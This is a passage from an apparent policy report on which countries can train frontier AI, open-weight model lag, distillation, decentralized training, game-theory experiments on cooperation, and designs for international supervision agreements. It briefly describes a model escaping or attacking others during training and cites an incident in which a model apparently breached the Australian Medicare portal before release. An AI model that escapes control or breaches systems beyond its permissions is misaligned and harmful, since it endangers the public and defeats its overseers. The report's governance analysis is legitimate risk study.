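| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 | 28,000 | 4,700 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.4 | 11,000 | 660 |
| 60 times | MIRI, average | 1.0 | 2,800 | 50 |

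If the compute needed to train such a model falls 6-fold a year, all five countries with a located site could train one within a year without building anything new. After two years, training would take about 4,700 H100e, and Britain, France, Germany and Japan would very probably qualify as well. If the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, after two years it would be below the roughly 758 H100s at which the new American rule on remote access begins to apply.

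The size of the first training run to reach a capability is an upper limit on the compute that capability requires, so a count based on it can be too low from the first day. In a table from Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147.4 on the ECI in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 86 times less compute in under seven months, a much faster decline than even MIRI's average. But two weeks after Grok 4 came out, Alibaba released a model that scored within two points of it and used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's score therefore probably never required so much compute, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

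The count could also stay valid longer than measured algorithmic progress suggests. Epoch AI describes experiments in which newer methods save more compute on larger runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from scaling up a few inventions, and a country limited to small runs would get less of it. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a modern run, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

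### Open-weight models

A country does not need to train a model if someone else publishes one. Anyone with enough chips can run or alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

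The lag is longer in hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in summer 2026 and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. The US government's testing center, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but rated it well below the strongest closed American models.

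These lags measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach today's leaders, which is harder to estimate. The distinction matters after a leader suddenly jumps ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Anthropic's newest model was already 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the same index. Public tests can also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Poor hosting of the open models on the private tests may explain part of that difference.

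A simple calculation gives a sense of what lag to expect. Suppose a follower has 1/g of the leader's compute and equally good methods. If the leader's compute grows 5 times a year and methods improve r times a year, the follower is behind by

ln(g) ÷ ln(5r) years

A follower with a tenth of the compute would lag by about 10 months at r = 3, 8 months at r = 6 and 6 months at r = 16. A tenth is realistic, or even generous. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. The measured lag of four months is shorter than all of these estimates. Either the followers' methods are improving unusually fast, or public tests overstate their models' abilities, or they are learning from the leaders' models.

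The lag between published models and the frontier affects how long the count stays valid more than the fall in the compute needed for training does. Even if that compute falls 16-fold a year, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 17 months to shrink to 10²⁵ FLOP, while publishing model weights can put a similar capability within reach of nearly every country in four to seven months. The chips needed to run a model are not a lasting barrier, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. But the lag depends on a few companies choosing to publish. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba stopped, it would grow at once, while the compute needed for training would keep falling.

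### Training on another model's outputs

Followers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, which predates the current generation of models, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for frontier models, which nobody has shown, a run that needs 170,000 H100e would need about 5,000.

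The 3% covers only the second run, not the training of the larger model. Copying that model does not produce anything better than the original, so a country that relied on distillation alone would always need a leader elsewhere to copy. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* concluded that fast catch-up is less worrying for governance if it depends on copying, because a pause by the leaders would then also stall the followers. How much this holds depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, and there is little evidence on that.

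Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best recent case. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key tests, though those tests did not mainly measure hacking. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes the result mostly to ordinary work on data, algorithms and training tasks, and little of it to copying. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* counters that even a small contribution from copying can close the last and most expensive part of the gap. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the question, and neither Interconnects nor Sequoia had access to Moonshot's training records.

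American developers can make copying harder by vetting customers and limiting how much each account can extract. Sequoia expects such measures to slow Chinese companies but not to stop state-backed copying. If the measures worked, the catch-up rate would probably fall toward the lower estimates of 3 or 6 times a year, and the count of capable countries would rise more slowly.

### Training spread over distant sites

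Host counts assume that a training run happens in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways a run might be spread across sites. A large company could link its own data centers across long distances, or volunteers and small firms could pool their machines over the internet.

Both rely on making the machines communicate less. Under a method called DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the groups combine their changes, instead of combining them after every step. This cuts communication about 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) used it in *OpenDiLoCo* to train a small model across three countries on two continents, and kept the chips busy 90 to 95% of the time.

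Decentralized training wastes more compute as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group to eight wastes as much compute as cutting the budget by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as many FLOP as a single site. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that these projects will find enough chips to catch up this decade.

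A decentralized network could reach a fixed compute threshold much sooner. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was performing about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. At that speed it would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 130 days, although the model would be somewhat worse than one trained at a single site with the same compute. Such a run has no host state in the usual sense, because a government could shut down the machines on its own territory and the rest could carry on. If a company coordinated the network, its home state would have more influence.

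Linking a large company's own sites would change the frontier count more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt single sites first. China has a stronger reason to try, because Ulanqab and Horinger each fall short of the 2025 bar but would pass it together without new chips. The two sites have different operators, and there is no public evidence that anyone has linked them.

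### The objection that finished models matter more

A finished model is a file, and anyone who holds or uses it can do harm without training anything. In the basic theoretical model of Pilz and colleagues, each developer has only the capabilities it can train for itself, but they add that others can get those capabilities through paid access, published parameters or theft. This suggests that a list of training hosts covers the wrong actors, though whether it does depends on the danger in question.

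| Danger | Who or what could let it happen | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes or attacks others during training | The developer and the governments able to stop the run | Training hosts and developers' home states |
| A model does the same while its developer uses it internally | The developer, at any site where it runs the model | Home states, and hosts of inference sites |
| Thieves steal an unpublished model | Any site that stores a copy | Hosts of every site with a copy |
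| A customer misuses a closed model | The developer's checks on its customers | Home states of developers |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Anyone with the chips to run it | Nearly every country |
| Someone builds a small specialised model | Laboratories with modest compute | Nearly every country |

The objection fully succeeds for open-weight models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Supervision of data centers by Malaysia or Portugal would make no difference to an attacker who downloaded the model at home.

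Even a count of the countries that can train models at 10²⁵ FLOP understates the risk from small specialised models. AlphaFold, an early model for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 running at 35% of peak could complete in about three days. Pilz and colleagues warn that related tools could one day help someone design a biological weapon, but they still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

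For theft, the objection is partly right. A developer that serves customers around the world may store copies of its model at many more sites than it trains on, so the least protected inference site could be the weak point. But these sites are limited in number and their owners know where they are, unlike downloaded copies of a published model. For a model that gets out of control before release, as in the Medicare breach, the training hosts and the developer's home state are still the right places to look.

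Before a developer releases a model's weights, its home state can forbid the release, and the country hosting the training can stop the run. After release, nobody can recall the weights, and an enormous number of people could misuse them. Few companies release open-weight models close to the frontier, and most of them are Chinese, so very few governments could prevent such a release.

Others can prepare in the months between a closed model's first dangerous capability and the first open-weight copy. AISI has warned that defenders now have less time, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders get the tools too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive says such systems can fend off millions of attacks. A critic in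 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The US government's voluntary framework for checking new models' cyber risks reportedly covers only certain closed models.

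## Testing whether fewer parties find it easier to cooperate

Until 2028, probably only one or two countries will be able to host the largest training runs, and very few governments could prevent the release of a near-frontier model. People who hope for an agreement often treat these small numbers as good news. In economic theory and laboratory games, how much small numbers help depends on what stops the parties from cooperating. If they only doubt what the others will do, two parties do far better than three. If they are racing for a prize, having fewer parties helps less, and the hostility between them can matter as much as their number.

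### Olson's case for small groups

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People with a common interest often fail to act on it because each can benefit without contributing, and the temptation to free-ride grows with the size of the group. Suppose a contribution costs 10 and creates benefits worth 24, spread equally over the members. A contributor in a group of two gets back 12 and gains even if the other member does nothing, but in a group of three she gets back 8 and loses money.

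Olson also described a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains more from a shared good than the full cost of providing it. That member will provide the good alone, though perhaps too little of it, because the member ignores what the others gain. The United States may be such a member for safety research, since a reliable way to keep a model under control could easily be worth more to it than the research costs.

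When the lowest effort sets everyone's protection, no country can be privileged in this sense, because raising its own effort doesn't raise the minimum. The most it can do alone is pay or press the least careful country to improve. Free-riding is also weaker here, as Hirshleifer argued. Olson's main reason for preferring small groups therefore mostly doesn't apply, and any advantage of small numbers must have another cause.

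### The weakest-link game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned the minimum rule into a game for students. In each round, every player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, then earns this amount in dollars:

0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort + 0.60

| Player's own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
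|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and a player who drops to 6 gets only $1.20. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70, and a player who alone moves up to 2 gets $0.60, because the minimum is still 1. Nobody gains by moving alone from either position, and the same is true when everyone chooses any one of the five levels in between. Economists call such a position a Nash equilibrium. Every player does best when everyone chooses 7 and has no reason to cheat, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the others will do, or "strategic uncertainty".

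Doubt about what others would choose was enough to make large groups stop cooperating. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes how groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds and heard only the lowest choice after each one. Their efforts varied widely at first, but 72% of the players had fallen to 1 by the end. The students understood the game, since 84% chose 7 immediately when the experimenters made effort free, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% fell to 1 within five rounds, despite their success in the free rounds.

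Pairs with the same payoffs did much better, provided the partners stayed together. Within seven rounds, 90% of those players had reached an effort of 7. When the experimenters changed the pairings every round, efforts showed no clear trend. The United States and China cannot change partners, so the fixed pairs are the closer comparison.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) pooled the results of this and later experiments by group size. The last column of the table is calculated separately, from the original payoffs. It shows how likely each other player must be to choose 7 for 7 to pay more on average than 1, assuming the players choose independently and only between those two numbers.

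| Group size | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | about 95% |

Choosing 7 is worthwhile for a player only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose it too. With one partner, the player needs to be 50% confident in that person. With 15 others, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each, since 0.95 to the 15th power is just under one half. Small groups succeed because each player has fewer people to be sure of, which differs from Olson's reason.

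Cooperation falls most steeply from two players to three. Three countries (the United States, China and Malaysia) can host a training run the size of the largest known one in 2025, so it matters whether Malaysia decides for itself or follows one of the others. Unlike these students, governments can also talk to each other. According to Weber, communication helps small groups but often isn't enough for large ones.

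Cooperation is also harder when effort costs more. For 7 to be worth choosing, the chance that everyone else chooses it must be at least the cost of a unit of effort divided by the gain from raising the minimum by one unit, here 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%. If a unit cost 15 cents instead of 10, a player would need 75% confidence in a single partner, or 87% in each of two. Later experimenters found that even pairs can fail to cooperate when effort costs enough. Even between two parties, a precaution that delays a training run by a week is therefore a more promising subject for an agreement than one that delays it by a year.

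### Adding members slowly

Many large firms and communities cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Weber suspected that they had started small. He gathered groups of 12 students and cut every payoff by 40 cents, so that a careful player in a careless group lost money. In five groups, all 12 students played from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in each.

Twelve other groups began with two players and grew to 12 over 22 rounds, nearly always by one newcomer at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine of these groups, each newcomer had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and the others knew this. Three of the nine stayed at 7 until they reached 12 members. One held at 5 and another at 3 for most of their time at full size, and four ended up at 1. In the remaining three groups, newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about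 the earlier rounds. All three were at 1 by the time they had eight members, and in each, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn.

Effort stayed high as newcomers joined only when the founding pair already cooperated, the group grew slowly, and everyone knew that the newcomers had seen its record. Even then, fewer than half the groups held at 5 or above. When whole groups are compared, the evidence that growing with a known history works better than starting large is weak (p = 0.1). The timing of the failures is more informative, since 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest effort came in a round when the group grew.

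In a follow-up, Weber had one participant in each session act as manager and decide how fast to add members. All four managers added them too fast, and the lowest effort fell. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7. A government negotiating with new host states would be similarly tempted to admit them all at once, because each one left outside is a possible weak link.

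### Choosing partners

In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) let players in some groups choose whom to play with. Groups of 8 and 24 played the 1990 game for 30 rounds with the original payoffs. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the others, two players interacted only if both wanted to. Each player's result then depended on the lowest effort among their own partners, and their earnings shrank in proportion to the number of partners they lacked. All players could see what every other player had done in past rounds.

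| | Average effort | Average lowest effort |
|---|---|---|
| 8 players, no choice of partners | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 players, free choice | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 players, no choice of partners | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 players, free choice | 6.83 | 5.41 |

The groups without a choice mostly followed the earlier pattern, although three of the eight smaller ones reached 7 for part of the game. With free choice, nine of the ten smaller groups settled at 7 within ten rounds. Group size made little difference, but only three groups of 24 played each version.

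Exclusion drove the result. In groups of 8, players had a 38.5% chance of dropping a partner in the next round if that partner had put in the least effort among their partners, and a 0.6% chance if the partner had matched or exceeded their own effort. Between 72% and 81% of the excluded low-effort players then raised their effort, and the others let them back in. Dropping a partner cost the excluder money in the short term in slightly more than half of cases. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave and merge groups, and large groups with high effort formed in most communities.

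In the laboratory, exclusion cost the excluded player money and protected the player who excluded them from their low effort. Governments already exclude one another, for example by withholding chips, but export controls can only penalise the excluded country. A pathogen designed with help from a model in a careless country can still spread to a neighbour that has cut all ties with it. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the experiment, adds that choosing partners helped even when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the protection, which exclusion cannot provide against a global danger.

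### Races between rivals

In a race, unlike in the weakest-link game, a competitor may gain from being less careful than the others, because skipping safety work may let it finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

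In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because both outcomes need the winner's AI to succeed. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. At the stable point the gain equals the loss:

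(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, because there are few teams or little enmity, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, adding teams or enmity lowers safety. More teams lower safety because each is less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster it would cause if it won.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with μ = 2, meaning that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team can gain by abandoning safety. The percentages show how the risk changes from case to case and are not forecasts for AI.

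| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Fewer teams are safer in every column here, but five half-hostile teams that know each other's capabilities are only slightly more dangerous than two fully hostile ones. In other cases, fewer teams can be more dangerous. With μ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 3.1% for three. Only a weak team takes chances in that case, and it is less likely to win against two rivals than against one.

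Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more gives none.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about openness. They model states that trade safety against speed in pursuit of a dangerous military technology, and vary how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. States that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they race harder. On balance, states that know each other's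 capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own, unless the race is highly decisive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, so it falls within that exception and the two results are compatible.

### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. The model has only two competitors, a leader and a laggard, so the number of parties cannot explain differences in its results. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. This restraint breaks down when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is capable. The same two countries could move from one situation to the other without a third joining.

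The worry about laggards has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human participants run a simplified race and found that falling behind drove them to develop AI unsafely. Losing players may gamble because they have less to protect, but people playing for small sums in a laboratory may behave differently from governments with staff and advisers.

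*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can enforce itself because each side loses something if it ends. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. One plausible reason is that a laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little to gain by sharing discoveries in exchange for restraint.

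Newer models describe companies more than states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the same risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and stop racing if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, warn about teams knowing too much about each other. The findings differ because firms that have promised to go slowly use this information to check that their rivals are doing the same, while teams with no such promise use it to judge how many corners to cut.

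### The United States and China as a pair

Like the successful laboratory pairs, Washington and Beijing are two parties that cannot leave and will deal with each other repeatedly. If each prefers that both be careful, even with the burden of its own precautions, the evidence from fixed pairs is encouraging. But the two differ from the students in ways the experiments did not test.

Hostility is the easiest to add to the game. Suppose each of two players counts every dollar the other earns as a loss of h dollars to itself. When both choose 7 and one drops to 6, that player loses 10 cents and the other loses 20. The drop is worth making if 0.20 × h is greater than 0.10, so h must be above 0.5. A player who would give up more than 50 cents to cost the rival a dollar will therefore undercut any shared level of effort above 1, and both choosing 1 becomes the only stable outcome. Having only two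 parties gives no protection against this. An official who sees a Chinese setback as an American gain, or the reverse, may have an h above 0.5 without wanting a catastrophe.

The students also had equal payoffs, whereas the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead is good for safety because the leader can be careful and still win. But only the winner can cause a disaster in that model, so the laggard's carelessness does no harm. If a smaller Chinese run could also cause a global catastrophe, as the weakest-link view holds, an American lead would make American runs safer without changing China's supervision. Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that the lead could even weaken China's supervision if China is capable and relations are very bad. The laboratory game, by contrast, includes the harm a careless laggard can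 do but leaves out the prize for winning.

How much winning matters depends on how long a lead lasts. If a rival can match a new model within months, being first brings some revenue and prestige, and the race is not very decisive. If the first developer to automate its own research could pull away for good, a small lead would decide the race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues would both expect openness about capabilities to raise the risk. Nobody knows which is true, and each government's behaviour probably depends more on what it believes about this than on the facts.

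The students learned the exact lowest effort immediately and for free, but governments would not. A lapse at a data center may stay hidden for months, as OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal did, and a poorly supervised run that happens to end well leaves no trace. Officials would have to guess the other side's effort, so the confidence that pairs of students built in a few rounds might take governments years. Judging by the models, a country should show a rival its precautions but keep quiet about its capabilities. In practice, though, an inspector who checks how a company monitors a run will usually learn how big the run is.

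There may also be more than two players. In the race models, a player is anyone who chooses their own safety level, so the United States has at least five and China several more unless each government holds its developers to a common level. Setting a common level domestically would reduce the number of players more than keeping a Gulf state from becoming a host.

The students who ended a round at 1 lost 60 cents compared with the best outcome, then played again. The pairs that reached 7 sometimes needed several rounds to get there, and the groups in Riedl and colleagues' experiment learned to cooperate by seeing low effort and punishing it. Two governments could practise in the same way on minor incidents, but a weakest-link catastrophe would leave them no later round in which to do better.

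## Choosing an agreement that fits two leading powers and several hosts

Governments would need to agree on supervision before the worst lapse happens, and the right form of agreement depends on where that lapse is likely to happen. Terms that would bind Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which need American chips, might have no effect on the United States or China.

### Four designs and who proposes them

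| Design | Who must join | What members can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | Two governments | Their own developers everywhere, and each other's large sites from outside | One side cheats or leaves, or a third country's developer catches up |
| Safety terms on chip licenses | The United States and the other chip suppliers | Sites that need foreign chips, mostly before delivery | Suppliers relax the terms, or buyers make their own chips |
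| Compact among host states | Every country with a large enough site | Buildings, power supply and imports on their own territory | A host stays out to attract business |
| Wide treaty | Most of the world | Whatever an international agency may inspect | Talks drag on, duties stay vague, or a power refuses to join |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race toward AI far more capable than people, published a draft agreement in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the FLOP used in a training run and track AI chips to enforce the cap. A US–China agreement has the fewest parties and reaches the most frontier developers, because each government can give orders to its own companies wherever their chips are. It would cover ByteDance in Johor as well as in Inner Mongolia, but not a French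 developer training in France.

If one of the two powers is the weakest link, this is the only design that deals with it directly. But the careless power still has to consent, and a government that underrates the danger or thinks it is winning has little reason to. The other side would need to offer something in return. Easier access to chips is an obvious offer to Beijing, but *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left chip controls out of the system he proposed to Chinese officials in September. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had argued that handling chips in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Keeping chips separate may make talks easier to start, but it also leaves the two sides less to trade.

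In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, proposed a version of the license design called "Chips for Peace". The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The security standards in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule were a partial attempt at this. A safety license could require notice of any run above a set size, access for outside testers, and a shutdown procedure that the operator and the host have rehearsed. A host would have a continuing reason to comply because frontier training keeps growing, so it would soon need more chips.

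Export license terms cannot constrain the United States or China if either is careless about its own training. The United States needs no export license to supply its own sites, and Huawei's 2026 output could by itself supply China with enough chips for several runs the size of the largest known one of 2025. Washington can also abandon the terms on its own, as it did with the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it.

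Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to show that it enforces agreed standards on its AI developers. Members would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or import goods made with their AI. Civil aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits national regulators, and some governments bar airlines based in countries with poor oversight. A compact among host states could use this method and decide which countries must join by the size of their largest site.

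The penalty would work on a small host that depends on trade and foreign chips. If the careless country were the United States or China, the others would have to cut themselves off from one of the world's two largest economies, and few would. If neither power joined the compact, its members could still refuse to host a careless American or Chinese developer, but the developer would probably train at home instead.

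The broadest proposals come from public campaigns and from China. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization open to all countries. In September more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. A wide treaty could cover future hosts, sites that only store copies of models, and countries where people run open-weight models, none of which a US–China agreement would cover.

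Treaties often attract many members by exempting the activities those members care about most. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets its parties exclude national security activities and largely leaves out research on systems not yet in use, so it would barely apply to a training run. A careless power could stay out of a wide treaty, or sign it and use its veto in the UN Security Council to block enforcement. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

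### The designs with numbers

The risk formula shows how much it matters which country has the weakest link. Suppose that the United States, China and three other host countries each have one site. One site has a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the other four have a 1% chance each. Suppose also that the wide treaty covers all five sites and cuts the risk at each by a tenth, while any other agreement halves the risk at each site it covers. These figures and assumptions are invented.

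| Agreement | Sites covered | Careless site in the US | Careless site in China | Careless site in another host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| US–China agreement | Two powers | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12.7% |
| License terms | Three other hosts | 12.2% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Host compact without China | United States and three other hosts | 7.4% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Wide treaty | All five, weakly | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
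| US–China agreement and license terms | All five | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The 7.4% for a careless American site assumes that three smaller members can make the United States comply with the compact. If they can't, the figure is 12.2%, the same as for license terms. The wide treaty would match the US–China agreement's 8.3% if it cut every site's risk by about 40%. But a duty that strict is harder to agree on when more countries have to accept it.

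The combination is the better choice when the weakest link is unknown. It needs no single large negotiation, because Washington and Beijing could agree on terms for their own developers, and the United States could write the same terms into licenses for other hosts. China would have to do the same if it began exporting enough chips for a frontier site. But a developer in a country that needs no license, such as France, would be covered only if its government joined.

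### What concentration does for checking

Frontier training needs so many chips in one place that only a limited number of sites can exist. The world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents could fill at most 22 sites of 870,000, the size extrapolated for the largest runs of late 2026. They could instead fill at most 117 sites able to complete the largest known run of 2025 in 100 days, or about 6,000 able to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. A similar agency could cope with 117 sites but would struggle with 6,000.

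Satellite images can show a large site while it is still under construction, and Epoch AI's database uses them this way. Power records add a second check, because a site for the 2025 run draws well over 100 megawatts and a grid company knows which customers use that much. If a declared site uses far more electricity than its declared chips need, inspectors have a reason to ask why.

Inspectors could use sales records to find undeclared chips. They could add up the chips that the few large designers and manufacturers have shipped, subtract those counted at declared sites, and look for the rest. This method needs very good records. If the accounts missed 3% of the world's chips, roughly Epoch AI's median estimate of the share already smuggled into China, the missing 600,000 H100e would be enough for three undeclared sites of 170,000 H100e each.

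Concentration helps least with checking the United States and China, where checking matters most. American officials can obtain records from American chip designers about sites in Malaysia or the Gulf, but they cannot obtain Huawei's. Chinese officials cannot obtain records from Google, which designs many of its own chips and uses them in its own data centers. Each power would have to give the other access to its companies' records, which neither has offered to do.

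These checks find sites but don't show how carefully a developer supervises a run. A building looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Power and sales records are only as reliable as the people who keep them, and all outside checks become less reliable as runs get smaller or spread over several places. To judge supervision, inspectors need access to the developer's staff, safety tests and incident logs. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal came from OpenAI, one of the best-known companies in the world, which found it only by searching its own records.

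### Ozone chemicals, uranium and ship registries

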